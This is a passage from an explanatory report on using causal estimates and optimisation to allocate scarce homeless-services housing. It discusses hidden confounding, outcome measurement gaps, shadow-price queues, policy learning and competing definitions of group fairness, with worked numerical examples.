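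This is an extreme case, since subsidies can also draw in landlords who would not otherwise have let to these tenants. But Blackwell and Gross found clear signs of crowding. They measured how busy a provider was by comparing the number of its clients looking for homes with its peak number. Their estimate implies that clients of a provider at its peak were about 10 percentage points less likely to secure a home than clients of one at half its peak. The rate of securing a home was 11 points lower where local rents were $1,000 higher.

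An allocation policy that kept the number of subsidies fixed might not increase overall competition for housing, but it could concentrate that competition, for example by steering subsidies towards single adults who all want small flats in the same district. Estimates based on the old pattern of competition would then be too optimistic.

### Stability over time

A policy learned from old records will work as expected only if the joint distribution of X and the potential outcomes is the same when the policy is used as when the records were collected. If only the mix of applicants changes, the individual effect estimates may still be right, but the agency will misjudge how many people are competing for each place. If the programmes or the housing market change, the effect estimates become outdated.

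The system that Kube and colleagues' model had learned from soon ceased to exist. By 2015, new software could not match households to their earlier records, and providers were reorganising their services to comply with the federal rules on coordinated entry, which separated prevention from the other programmes.

Tang and colleagues built their policy on records from 2015 to 2017 and tested it on people assessed in 2018 and 2019, which is a partial check on stability over time. They also assume that people's characteristics and potential outcomes do not change much while they wait for a place. Blackwell and Gross found that the average effect of rapid rehousing was similar for people who enrolled in 2017 and in 2019, which offers some reassurance. But similar averages could hide changes in who benefits, and an optimiser depends on how the benefit differs between people.

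### Outcomes that depend on contact with the system

Even if all these assumptions held, the outcome in the database might not be the one that matters. Homeless services record when someone comes back but seldom know whether that person is housed. Tang and colleagues count a person as a success if the records show no new enrolment in a shelter, safe haven or street outreach programme within two years. But a person who moves to another state, goes to jail, dies or stops asking for help has no new enrolment either.

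The problem is greatest for people who received services only. Their two years begin with their first recorded service, when they are still homeless. Someone who then spends the whole period in a tent, without any further recorded contact, counts as having exited homelessness.

If returns to homeless services are measured only from enrolment records, a shortage of shelter beds can make a homeless system look more successful, because households that ask for help again and get none are counted as successes. St. Louis had a homeless hotline that recorded every call, so its data include these households. Of the 3,987 households that sought help again within two years, 1,921 called the hotline but did not enter another programme in that time, most often because no service was available. With enrolment records alone, the rate of return would have been 14.8% instead of 28.6%.

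Los Angeles benefit records show a similar pattern. Among people who enrolled in rapid rehousing but did not secure a subsidised home, 39.6% used a shelter or street outreach again within four years, while 61.2% had unstable housing according to their benefit applications. Part of the gap arises because the benefits measure includes people temporarily staying with others. The estimated effect of the subsidy also differs by measure, with a 30% reduction in service use but only a 13% reduction in unstable housing.

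Missing returns can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose a programme cuts the true rate of return from 40% to 30% in each of two groups, but the database records 90% of returns in the first group and only 50% in the second. The recorded rates fall from 36% to 27% in the first group and from 20% to 15% in the second. The programme seems to help the first group nearly twice as much, so an optimiser would allocate the places to that group. The second group would also seem to need less help, because its recorded rate without the programme is lower.

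Such gaps could plausibly follow racial lines. The community advisers in Los Angeles thought that distrust affected Black clients' answers to the VI-SPDAT, and the same distrust might also keep people away from outreach workers. Differences in policing could affect how many people of each race are in jail and so missing from the data. These are possibilities and not measured effects.

Blackwell and Gross give good reasons to think that missing returns did not produce their main result. Outreach workers are unlikely to know or care whether someone once had a subsidy, and the benefit records also show an improvement. In their simulations, only substantial errors in the outcome data would have made the effect statistically insignificant. But these arguments concern the average effect and would not rule out errors that differ between groups.

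### Bounding the hidden confounding

Since analysts cannot show that exchangeability holds, they can ask how badly it would have to fail to change the conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. A common version limits how far an unrecorded factor u could have shifted the odds of placement:

1/Γ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Γ.

Here e(x) is the ordinary propensity score, and e(x, u) is the chance of placement given the unrecorded factor u as well. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the example of the supportive relative, the overall chance of placement was 50% (odds of 1). It was 80% for people with such a relative (odds of 4) and 20% for people without one (odds of 1/4), so Γ was 4.

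An analyst who saw only the success rates of 0.72 and 0.38 could work out the range of effects compatible with each value of Γ. With Γ at 2, the range is about 0.05 to 0.5. It first reaches zero when Γ is about 2.2. With Γ at 4, it is −0.16 to 0.59, which includes the correct answer but also harmful effects.

Kallus and Zhou, in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018), use this reasoning to choose an allocation policy. Their method looks for the policy with the largest improvement over a baseline, such as current practice, under the worst hidden confounding that a chosen Γ allows. If Γ is large enough to cover the real confounding, the new policy should do no worse than the baseline, apart from sampling error. In the example of the two ethnic groups, a Γ of 4 would make the ranges for A and B overlap too much to justify giving every place to A.

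Analysts cannot determine Γ from the records. They can get a sense of scale by checking how strongly recorded factors, such as disability, shift the odds of placement, but unrecorded factors may matter more. A larger Γ is more cautious, but it also leads the method to keep current practice more often, even if that practice is unfair to some group.

### Caseworker leniency as an instrument

An *instrument* is something that affects which programme people get but is otherwise unrelated to their outcomes. Caseworkers can be an instrument if clients are assigned to them more or less at random and some caseworkers place clients in programmes more often than others do.

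Suppose lenient caseworkers place 60% of their clients and strict ones 40%. If the programme raises everyone's chance of success by 0.10, from an average of 0.50, then 56% of the lenient caseworkers' clients will succeed and 54% of the strict caseworkers' clients. Dividing the difference in success by the difference in placement gives 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.10, the true effect. This works even though each caseworker may have favoured clients with supportive relatives, because the comparison is between whole caseloads.

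*Housing the Homeless* (Cohen, 2024) used this approach for single adults in Los Angeles and found that rapid placement in a housing programme significantly reduced returns to the homeless system. The 2021 draft put the reduction at 20 percentage points over 18 months, from a baseline of 40%. Cohen's 2021 presentation of the paper measured leniency for a given client as the share of the caseworker's *other* clients who received housing assistance, so the client's own case did not affect the measure.

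The method fails if caseworkers affect outcomes in any other way. If the lenient caseworkers in the example also gave better advice, which raised their clients' success by a further two points, the estimate would be 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.20, double the true effect. Blackwell and Gross think such additional effects are very likely in rapid rehousing, where the same worker often helps with the search for a home and with problems afterwards. The bias is larger when caseworkers differ only a little in how often their clients get the service. In their data, a caseworker one standard deviation more successful at securing homes raised a client's chance of getting one by about two points. If such a caseworker also reduced returns by just 0.2 points through better support, the estimated effect of the subsidy would be too large by 10 points. Blackwell and Gross note that the workers in Cohen's study made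 the initial placement decision and may have had less influence later.

An instrument has two further drawbacks for allocation. It estimates the average effect only for people whose placement depended on which caseworker they got, not for those whom every caseworker would have placed or turned away. Cohen's main analysis also combines rapid rehousing with supportive housing, but an agency needs to know the effect of each.

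Using an instrument does not fill gaps in the outcome data either. *Elior Cohen’s “Housing the Homeless” Study (2024) Requires Some Important Caveats*, from the Cicero Institute, a policy advocacy group, points out that homeless-services databases usually stop tracking people once they sign a lease.

### Natural lotteries

Sometimes allocation depends much on chance, even though no one planned an experiment. An agency may draw lots among applicants with equal priority, or a suitable flat may happen to come free one week and not the next. Blackwell and Gross rely on the second kind of chance, comparing people who enrolled in the same rapid rehousing project in the same month. Within these groups, people who secured a home and people who did not looked alike on about 30 recorded characteristics taken together.

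Their main estimate is that securing a home reduced returns by about 12 percentage points over four years. But the data did not include credit records or past evictions, either of which could put off a landlord and also lead to later homelessness. As a stricter test, they dropped anyone in the comparison group who had returned to homeless services, visited an emergency room, gone to jail or had a similar crisis in the first year. This removed about half of the group and reduced the estimated effect over the next three years from 5.4 points to 2.8. They used caseworker leniency to set an upper limit of 20 points and conclude that the true effect lies between 3 and 20. The range is best read as a rough guide, because its two ends cover different periods and both depend on judgements about the direction of the bias.

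Serving eligible applicants in the order they apply is also not equivalent to a lottery. For new supportive housing, the 2023 Los Angeles guidance told staff to notify twice as many people as there were units, and applications were then processed in the order they arrived. If 100 eligible people applied for 50 units, the first 50 were probably more likely to have a working phone, their papers in order and an attentive caseworker. These advantages could also help someone keep a home, so comparing the first 50 with the rest could confuse their effect with the effect of the housing.

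## How do estimates become an allocation when places are limited?

An agency with one programme and an effect estimate for every applicant can rank applicants by estimated effect and work down the list until the places run out. With 1,000 applicants and 100 places, the cut-off is the estimated effect for the 100th person on the list. As *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) recounts, Bhattacharya and Dupas showed in 2012 that this kind of threshold gives the largest total benefit under a fixed budget. When some people cost more to serve than others, the threshold applies to the gain adjusted for cost. Raising one person's chance of stable housing by 20 percentage points for $10,000 then takes priority over raising another's by 30 points for $30,000.

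When there are several programmes, filling them one after another in this way can make the total gain smaller than it could be. Suppose one applicant would gain 40 points from supportive housing and 35 from a rent subsidy, and another would gain 38 and 5. Supportive housing helps the first applicant slightly more than the second, but if the first takes it, the second is left with the subsidy and their combined gain is 45 points. If the first takes the subsidy and the second takes supportive housing, their combined gain is 73 points.

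### Four applicants and two places

In this example, four applicants, A to D, are competing for one place in supportive housing and one in rapid rehousing. The table gives each person's chance of stable housing under each option, assuming the estimates are correct.

| Applicant | Nothing | Rapid rehousing | Supportive housing | Gain from rapid rehousing | Gain from supportive housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
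| A | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

There are 12 ways to fill both places. The best one gives A supportive housing and B rapid rehousing, which raises the expected number of people housed by 0.65, from 1.40 to 2.05.

If an agency served the people with the lowest baselines first, it would give D supportive housing and A rapid rehousing. The gain would be 0.35, just over half the gain from the best allocation. The best allocation gives supportive housing, the most intensive programme, to A, who is the second worst off, because it would raise A's chance by twice as many points as D's. D, the worst off, gets nothing, even though supportive housing would triple D's chance. C, the best off, also gets nothing.

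### Solving each week's allocation at once

Nobody can list every possible allocation for a whole city, so researchers use optimisation software. Kube and colleagues did this for 10,043 households that entered the St. Louis system over 166 weeks, or about 60 a week. For each week they solved an *integer programme*, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers:

minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

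subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every household i,

Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ Cⱼ for every service j,

with every xᵢⱼ equal to 0 or 1.

Here xᵢⱼ is 1 if household i gets service j, and pᵢⱼ is the household's predicted chance of returning to homelessness if it does, so the sum is the expected number of returns. The constraints give every household exactly one service and keep each service within its capacity, Cⱼ. Kube and colleagues set Cⱼ to the number of households that actually entered the service that week, so the optimiser could only reassign households among existing places. They kept ineligible households out of prevention by setting their pᵢⱼ for that service to 1.

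The problem is equivalent to matching two sets of points in a network, a well-known task with fast solution methods. Solving each week's allocation took 0.03 seconds on average. Conditions are also easy to add, such as a limit on how far any household's predicted risk may rise above its predicted risk under its actual placement.

One drawback is that a person's result depends on who else applies that week. If only C and D applied for the two places, C would get rapid rehousing and D supportive housing. If A and B applied in the same week, C and D would both get nothing. Tang and colleagues object that such differences seem unfair and are hard to explain to the people affected. A live system would also have to hold homes empty while a batch of applicants built up. The weekly optimiser also does not account for people who might arrive the next week and gain more.

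### Queues with optimised eligibility rules

Using queues avoids the need to allocate places in batches. In *Learning Resource Allocation Policies from Observational Data*, Rahmattalabi and colleagues sort people into queues by their characteristics and decide which programmes each queue is eligible for. When a home comes free, it goes to the person who has waited longest in the eligible queues. The VI-SPDAT bands already work much like this, but Rahmattalabi and colleagues use data to set both the bands and the eligibility.

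The queues come from causal trees. One compares supportive housing with services only, and another compares rapid rehousing with services only. For example, the supportive-housing tree might divide the vulnerability scores into 0–6, 7–10 and 11–17, and the rapid-rehousing tree might divide them into 0–8 and 9–17. Combining the cuts produces four queues, for scores of 0–6, 7–8, 9–10 and 11–17. Each tree uses only the records for two programmes, so the method then re-estimates the effects for every queue with doubly robust scores.

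A *mixed-integer programme*, in which only some variables must be whole numbers, decides which queues to connect to which programmes. It maximises

Σ_q Σ_r τ_qr F_qr,

where τ_qr is the estimated effect of programme r on people in queue q, and F_qr is the rate at which people in that queue receive it. The agency controls these rates only indirectly. Connecting a queue to supportive housing lets its members compete for supportive homes, but how many they get depends on how many people are waiting in the other connected queues. Rahmattalabi and colleagues approximate the rates with a result from queueing theory. It assumes that people and places arrive at random but at steady average rates, and that the system runs close to full capacity. Services only counts as one of the programmes, with enough places for everyone who does not get housing.

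Some further constraints keep the average wait as short as it would be in a single queue open to everyone, and others can impose fairness between groups. If supply changes, the agency has to rerun the optimisation. In the youth data, housing supply fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, so the eligibility rules had to be recalculated for the test period.

More queues allow finer targeting but make the system harder to explain. With simulated outcomes, going from one queue to several raised the value of the best policy by about 25%, and then the gains levelled off. Within a queue, only the order of arrival counts. If A and D had been in the same queue for supportive housing, D would have got the home by arriving a day earlier.

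### Shadow-price queues

Tang and colleagues keep the first-come, first-served queues but use prices to decide which one a person joins. Someone with characteristics x joins the queue for the programme t with the largest value of

m_t(x) − μ_t,

where m_t(x) is the person's predicted chance of a good outcome under programme t, and μ_t is the *shadow price* of a place in it. The price, which nobody pays, stands for the good that the place could do for someone else. Receiving nothing has a price of zero.

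Prices of 0.25 for supportive housing and 0.15 for rapid rehousing reproduce the best allocation in the example. With the prices subtracted, A's values are 0.20 for nothing, 0.20 for rapid rehousing and 0.35 for supportive housing, so A joins the supportive housing queue. B's values, in the same order, are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.55. B gets rapid rehousing because the 0.05 that B would gain from supportive housing instead is less than the 0.10 difference in price. C's values are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, and D's are 0.10, 0.00 and 0.05, so both get nothing.

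The idea comes from airlines and hotels, which can use such prices to decide whether to accept a booking. It suits Los Angeles because the rule needs only the applicant's own characteristics and a fixed set of prices. A rule that responded to the length of the queues would need to know who is still waiting, which the system there does not reliably track. People with identical records always join the same queue, whoever else applies. But this also means that a person in D's position gets the same answer every time. People assigned to nothing do not wait for a place.

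### Where the prices come from

To find the prices, Tang and colleagues first solve a linear optimisation problem using the past records. They choose each past applicant's probability of getting each programme to maximise the average predicted outcome, with the constraint that programme t takes, on average, no more than a share b_t of applicants. In the Los Angeles data, b_t was 14.2% for rapid rehousing.

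Every linear programme has a *dual*, a companion problem with one variable for each constraint. Here those variables are the prices, and the dual is to

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ max_t [m_t(xᵢ) − μ_t] + Σ_t μ_t b_t, with every μ_t ≥ 0.

The first part is the average of each person's best value after subtracting the price. The second is the total price of the available places, per applicant. For the four applicants, multiplying everything by four gives the sum of their best values plus one price for each place. Four pairs of prices show how the total behaves:

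| Price of supportive housing | Price of rapid rehousing | Sum of best values | Sum of prices | Total | Who would choose a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.45 | 0.00 | 2.45 | All four choose supportive housing |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.05 | 0.20 | 2.25 | All four choose supportive housing |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.65 | 0.40 | 2.05 | A chooses supportive housing, B rapid rehousing |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 2.20 | Nobody |

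If the prices are too low, too many people want the same place, and if they are too high, places stay empty. The total is never below the highest achievable number of people housed, and at the right prices it equals that number, 2.05.

Other prices would work too. One more supportive home would go to D and add 0.20, while losing the only one would subtract 0.40, so any price for supportive housing between 0.20 and 0.40 can work if the price of rapid rehousing is compatible with it. All of these prices lead to the same allocation in this example, but Tang and colleagues note that in general the solution may not be unique, so the method may not determine a single policy.

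### What the optimality theorem assumes

Tang and colleagues prove that, as the number of past records grows without limit, the long-run average outcome under their policy becomes at least as good as under any rule that uses only people's characteristics and stays within capacity.

The theorem requires the predictions m_t(x) to converge to the true values for every x at once, not just on average. Flexible methods such as nearest-neighbour estimation can achieve this, but only if exchangeability, positivity and consistency hold. Hidden confounding violates exchangeability and can therefore lead the policy to the wrong allocation. In simulations where the truth was known, policies using a wrongly specified outcome model generally did not reach the best possible result, even with large training samples.

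Predicted outcomes, and the differences between programmes, must also vary continuously from person to person, so that exact ties have no effect. Suppose a programme raised everyone's chance by exactly 0.10 and had places for a third of applicants. Its price would be 0.10, so everyone would be tied between the programme and nothing, and the rule would not determine which third to serve. A questionnaire with a fixed set of answers can create smaller ties of the same kind.

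The theorem also requires stability over time, and this includes the supply of places per applicant.

When records are limited, the prices can be wrong, and then too many people join a queue. In *Differentiating Through Dual Prices*, Haghi, Salmani and colleagues (2026) tested fitting the outcome models first and setting the prices afterwards. On four of six datasets, demand for the busiest scarce treatment exceeded its capacity. In the worst case, demand reached 116% of capacity, and the average wait was almost twice as long as under the alternative they propose.

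Their alternative trains the outcome models and the prices together, so that errors count for more when they would change who gets a scarce place. Demand stayed within capacity on all six datasets. In one simulation with ten treatments, the better-performing version raised the average outcome by 72%. The same version lowered the average outcome by 15% on data that combined real census records with simulated outcomes, and left about 40% of capacity unused on another dataset. None of the data came from homeless services.

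The conventional models also predicted people's true outcomes more accurately. This is a drawback of the newer method in a public service, because an agency using it could not tell applicants that it had based a decision on its best estimates of their chances.

### Searching for a simple rule directly

*Policy learning* does without individual predictions as the basis for the rule. The analyst picks a class of simple rules, such as all decision trees with two yes-or-no questions, and searches it for the rule with the best estimated result. For one programme, the estimated gain per applicant from a rule π is

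(1/n) Σᵢ π(xᵢ) sᵢ,

where π(xᵢ) is 1 if the rule selects person i and 0 if not, and sᵢ is that person's doubly robust score.

Suppose an agency has places for 10% of its applicants and is comparing two rules that would each fill them. One selects people over 55 with a disability, whose scores average 0.12. The other selects people with at least three shelter stays in the past year, whose scores average 0.18. The agency would choose the second rule and expect 18 extra good outcomes per 100 places instead of 12. If it had compared thousands of rules, luck would probably have inflated the highest average, as it can with the splits in a causal tree. Restricting the class of rules it considers reduces this problem.

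Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018) developed the theory for scores that use propensity weights, and Athey and Wager (2021) for doubly robust scores. Both papers prove a limit on the *regret*, which is how far the chosen rule falls short of the best rule in the class. The comparison is only with rules in that class, so if every two-question tree allocates housing poorly, the chosen tree will too.

According to *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026), Athey and Wager deal with limited places by considering only allocation rules that stay within the budget. Tang and colleagues object that this literature often leaves open how to search an abstract class of rules under budget or fairness constraints. They avoid this problem by considering every possible rule and deriving the form of the best one.

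Simple rules are more transparent. Under a rule with a few cut-offs, people can know from the start what they are eligible for, and caseworkers can explain why someone was turned down. Rahmattalabi and colleagues add that decision-makers can more easily spot a harmful rule and prevent the harm. Tang and colleagues also call their price rule interpretable, because it treats people with the same characteristics alike, but this is a weaker kind of transparency. A person in D's position could learn that the predicted gain of 0.20 was below the price of 0.25, but might have no way to check how either number was calculated.

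A simple allocation rule targets people less precisely than a complicated one, but how much an agency loses by using a simple rule depends on how accurate its individual estimates are. If those estimates are mostly noise, the finer distinctions in a complicated rule add little.

### How precise the estimates need to be

Poor estimates do not always lead to a poor allocation. In the four-person example, D's estimated gain from supportive housing is 0.20, but it would be worth giving D the home only if the true gain were more than 0.40.

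Casacuberta and Hardt (2026) prove this observation formally in *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates*. They consider M groups, such as schools or age brackets, and a budget that covers some of them. Estimating every group's average effect to within an error of ε takes a number of records proportional to M/ε². Under certain conditions, finding an allocation whose total benefit is within a fraction ε of the best takes only about M/ε. For 20 groups and an ε of 0.05, these expressions equal 8,000 and 400, though the actual numbers of records also depend on constants omitted here.

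Rough estimates can be enough because groups far above or below the cut-off are easy to classify, and misclassifying groups close to it causes little loss. Suppose every estimate is off by at most ρ. The share of groups that could end up on the wrong side of the cut-off is then roughly proportional to ρ, and so is the loss from each mistake. The total loss is proportional to ρ², so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter. Keeping the loss to ε therefore requires estimates accurate only to within about √ε.

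This works only if not too many groups fall near the cut-off. The theorem also assumes that either everyone in a group is treated or no one is, that all groups cost the same to treat, and that treatment harms no group on average. An agency can use its rough estimates to check how many groups are near the cut-off. If there are too many, it can collect more data or, if its budget is flexible, serve slightly more or fewer groups.

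Casacuberta and Hardt tested the idea on data from five randomised trials in education, economic development, employment and health care. They treated the estimates from each full trial as the truth and found that small samples led to nearly optimal allocations, with even fewer records than M/ε. But those full-trial estimates are noisy too, so the tests are stronger evidence that small samples agree with large ones than that either identifies the groups that gain most.

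Small effects also increase the number of records needed. The theorem uses a scale from 0 to 1 for effects. If they all lie between 0 and 0.1, as they might in many social programmes, the formula requires about 100 times as many records as it would if they were spread over the whole scale, for the same proportional loss.

The theorem offers no protection against hidden confounding, because it takes it for granted that more records bring the estimates closer to the truth.

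An allocation can also achieve close to the best possible total gain while serving very different people from those the best allocation would serve. If two neighbourhoods have true effects of 0.20 and 0.19 and a rough estimate reverses their order, the programme produces only one fewer good outcome per 100 places, but everyone in the neighbourhood with the larger effect loses access to it.

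## What can fairness mean when there is not enough for everyone?

An allocation that maximises the total gain can heavily favour one group even when the programmes work equally well for both groups on average. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, simulated 3,000 applicants from two equally large groups, with 1,000 places in each of three services. Average outcomes under each service were the same in both groups, but outcomes varied more from person to person in one group. When places were allocated to maximise the total gain, 65% of the more varied group got the service that was best for them, compared with 46% of the other group. A group with more varied responses contains more people with very large potential gains, and maximising the total gives them the places.

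Uneven records can have the same effect. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, consider an agency that knows much more about one group than about another. For people with sparse records, a model can give only estimates close to their group's average, so few of them reach the top of the list. When places are very scarce, nearly all can go to the group with better records, even if just as many people in the other group would have done well.

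An agency can add a fairness rule to prevent this, but it first has to choose what the rule should make equal.

### Equal access, equal outcomes or equal gains

In the formulas below, G is a person's group, π(X) is the programme the policy assigns to someone with characteristics X, and Y(π(X)) is their outcome in that programme. Y(0) is their outcome if they receive nothing.

*Allocation parity* means that groups receive each programme at equal rates:

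P(π(X) = t | G = g) = P(π(X) = t | G = h), for every programme t and all groups g and h.

Allocation parity rests on the idea that everyone has an equal claim on a public resource, so belonging to a group should not change a person's chances of getting it. An agency can check this by counting placements, without estimating any effects. Tang and colleagues report that policymakers in Los Angeles homeless services judge fairness this way. But *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (Jo, Tang and colleagues, 2022) points out that an agency could satisfy allocation parity while serving the least vulnerable people in each group.

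Jo and colleagues also distinguish the programme an agency recommends from the one a person receives. Caseworkers in Los Angeles have described Black clients who were recommended for housing but did not get it because no landlord would accept them. Equal rates of recommendation would hide this, so Jo and colleagues suggest also comparing how often people in each group do not receive what was recommended.

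*Parity among people with equal need* applies the same test separately at each level of need:

P(π(X) = t | G = g, L = ℓ) = P(π(X) = t | G = h, L = ℓ).

Here L is a measure of need, such as the VI-SPDAT score. The reasoning is that need, unlike group membership, is a legitimate ground for treating people differently. The rule also fits the federal guidance to house the most vulnerable people first. But it can be no fairer than the measure of need, and in Allegheny County the VI-SPDAT probably understated Black clients' risk.

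*Outcome parity* means that groups end up with equal average outcomes:

E[Y(π(X)) | G = g] = E[Y(π(X)) | G = h].

Jo and colleagues argue for equal outcomes where discrimination has left one group worse off before anyone applies for help. In that case, equal access would preserve the disadvantage, and repairing it may require giving that group more or better places. But outcomes also depend on rents, policing and much else that a housing agency does not control.

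*Gain parity* means that groups benefit equally on average from the allocation:

E[Y(π(X)) − Y(0) | G = g] = E[Y(π(X)) − Y(0) | G = h].

If fairness means that every group gains equally on average, the agency is responsible only for what it adds to people's chances of a good outcome. Equal gains leave any existing gap between groups in place, and they can require unequal access. If a programme adds 40 percentage points to the chances of people in one group and 20 points in another, the second group needs twice as many places per head.

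*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) calls rules about who gets the programme "action fairness" and rules about results "value fairness". Most research on fair policy learning has dealt with value fairness.

### Why equal access and equal outcomes conflict

Suppose a housing programme has two equally large groups of applicants. Without help, 60% of the better-off group and 40% of the worse-off group would find stable housing. The programme raises each participant's chance by 40 percentage points, but it has places for only 30% of all applicants.

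| Rule | Better-off group served | Worse-off group served | Better-off group housed | Worse-off group housed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation parity | 30% | 30% | 72% | 52% |
| Outcome parity | 5% | 55% | 62% | 62% |

Allocation parity leaves the outcome gap unchanged at 20 points. Outcome parity requires the two groups' rates of access to be 50 points apart, because each extra 10 points of access closes only 4 points of the gap. Under both rules, 62% of applicants are housed overall, so the agency can't choose between them on efficiency and has to decide which idea of fairness to follow.

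Scarcity can also make outcome parity impossible. Closing the gap requires places for at least 25% of applicants, with every place going to the worse-off group. If there are places for only 10%, giving them all to that group would still leave a gap of 12 points. For comparison, in the Los Angeles data that Tang and colleagues used to build their policy, the three housing programmes had places for 22.9% of the people assessed.

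Jo and colleagues prove that the conflict is general. They compare one programme with no programme and assume that it is not expected to harm anyone. If both groups receive it at the same rate r, their outcomes can be equal only if

r × (effect in the worse-off group − effect in the better-off group) = gap in outcomes without the programme.

With r at 30% and a gap of 20 points, the programme would have to add about 67 points more in the worse-off group than in the better-off group. If r were below 20%, no difference in effects would be large enough.

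Jo and colleagues put each group's average effect into this formula. That is correct only if the choice of recipients within a group is unrelated to how much they gain, because the formula depends on the effects among the people served. An agency could therefore satisfy both rules more easily than their theorem implies. It could choose people who gain a lot in the worse-off group and people who gain little in the better-off group, though this would deliberately waste places in the better-off group.

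Allocating by need does not remove the conflict, even with a perfectly accurate risk score. Suppose high-need people have a 25% chance of stable housing without help and everyone else has a 75% chance. If high-need people make up 30% of the better-off group and 70% of the worse-off group, the overall rates are 60% and 40%, as before. Serving every high-need person in both groups would take places for half of all applicants and still leave a gap of 4 points. With places for 10% of applicants, allocated by lot among high-need people, the gap would be about 17 points. Even with a place for every high-need person, the gap would close only if the programme added at least 50 points to a high-need person's chance.

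Jo and colleagues also show that a policy that uses estimated effects as well as risk can always match the outcome gap of one that uses risk alone, and can sometimes reduce it. But the policy may no longer put the most vulnerable people first. Adding other characteristics, still without group membership, can narrow the gap further. In their model, the risk and effect measures already contain everything relevant to outcomes, so another characteristic, such as neighbourhood, can help only by acting as a proxy for group membership.

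Using group membership directly works at least as well. It makes exact outcome parity possible if serving everyone in the worse-off group would raise its average by at least the original gap. The numerical example meets this condition, since the average would rise by 40 points and the gap is 20. But the condition leaves out the number of places, and with places for 10% of applicants the gap could not close.

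These results are for a fixed set of programmes. If Black tenants lose their homes more often because of how landlords treat them, changing that treatment could improve both access and outcomes, which might not be possible through any reallocation of the same places.

### Gains from the worst option and shortfalls from the best

Gain parity compares people's outcomes with what would have happened if they had received nothing. An agency could instead compare them with the best the system could have offered. *Shortfall parity* means that groups lose equally, on average, from not getting their best option:

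E[max_t m_t(X) − m_π(X) | G = g] = E[max_t m_t(X) − m_π(X) | G = h],

where m_t(X) is a person's predicted chance of a good outcome under programme t, and m_π(X) is the chance under the programme that the policy assigns. The moral idea, which comes from the theory of fair division, is that scarcity is a burden and groups should share it equally.

Mashiat and colleagues call this difference "regret", and show that it conflicts with equal gains. They measure gains from each person's worst option, which could be receiving nothing. For every person,

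gain + shortfall = chance under the best option − chance under the worst option.

The right-hand side does not depend on the allocation, so a policy can equalise both average gains and average shortfalls across two groups only if the average distance between the best and worst options is the same in both. If that distance averages 7 points in one group and 4 in the other, no policy can equalise both. When the distances differ, some policy will favour one group when measured by gains and the other when measured by shortfalls, unless every possible policy favours the same group by gains.

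Mashiat and colleagues found this reversal in real placements. They studied 3,375 households from the St. Louis records that had received transitional housing, rapid rehousing or emergency shelter, using Kube and colleagues' predictions for each service. A household's best and worst services differed by an average of 7 points for households without children and 4 points for those with children. Households without children gained 1.3 points more from their actual placements than households with children did, but fell 1.6 points further short of their best service. The placements therefore favoured households without children when judged by gain, and families when judged by shortfall.

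The same happened with race. Black men gained 2 points more than White men, but their shortfall was 0.9 points larger. Transitional housing was the predicted best option for 95% of Black men and 80% of White men. Young people with and without a disability had equal gains but unequal shortfalls.

Mashiat and colleagues' statistical tests show that the predictions differ between groups, but they do not show that the true effects differ. Hidden selection could easily produce differences of one or two points. The arithmetic behind the conflict holds whether or not the differences are real.

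Even the choice between measuring gains by subtraction or by division can affect whether they look equal. In the earlier example of four applicants, supportive housing would triple the chances of both A and D, but A would gain twice as many points. In a simplified model with two types of people, Mashiat and colleagues show that groups can have equal gains by both measures only if both groups have the same mix of starting points or everyone gets their worst option.

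### Protecting individuals and the worst off

Individuals can have good reason to complain even when group averages are equal. *Equal treatment of identical records* requires a policy to depend only on a person's recorded characteristics, so that two people with the same record get the same decision. Tang and colleagues take the idea from Dwork and colleagues, who argued in 2012 that similar people should receive similar treatment. This requirement makes decisions consistent and easier to justify. A lottery would also satisfy it in one sense, by giving people with identical records identical odds.

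This rule is a weak protection on its own. It doesn't limit how differently a policy may treat two people whose records differ slightly, and it doesn't account for anything missing from the records. If the records include race, a policy can satisfy the rule and still treat two otherwise identical people differently because of their race.

*Limits on individual losses* address a different complaint. Kube and colleagues found that the most efficient reallocation gave a significant fraction of households a service that raised their predicted risk of returning to homelessness. This is the reason for capping how far any household's risk may rise:

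pᵢ(new service) − pᵢ(actual service) ≤ c, for every household i,

where pᵢ is the household's predicted risk and c is the largest increase allowed. The moral reason is that an agency should not sacrifice some households to improve the total. But the cap takes the old allocation as the standard, so if one group used to receive more than its fair share, the cap helps it to keep the advantage.

An agency can protect a whole group in a similar way. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) examines how environmental policies could reduce the disparity between high-poverty and low-poverty areas while guaranteeing low-poverty areas the benefit they would have had under the most efficient policy. Meeting this guarantee took a budget at least 50% larger when money was tight, and at least 20% larger when it was more plentiful. The disparity was also larger than under a fair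 policy without the guarantee.

*Welfare functions* replace strict equality with a judgement about whose gains matter most. In the simplest version, the agency maximises

Σᵢ wᵢ × (gain to person i),

with larger weights wᵢ for people who are worse off. The moral reason is that the same improvement matters more to someone with less. If A and D were competing for a supportive home and nothing else were available, D would get it once the agency gave D's gain more than twice the weight of A's.

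The most extreme version is *max-min fairness*, which makes the outcome of the worst-off group as good as possible. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* cites work by Tan and colleagues (2022) that applies it to policy learning. In the two-group example, with places for 10% of applicants, max-min fairness gives every place to the worse-off group and leaves the remaining 12-point gap in place. Unlike outcome parity, it never counts a loss to the better-off group as an improvement in itself. Its drawback is that it moves places to the worst-off group however little they help that group.

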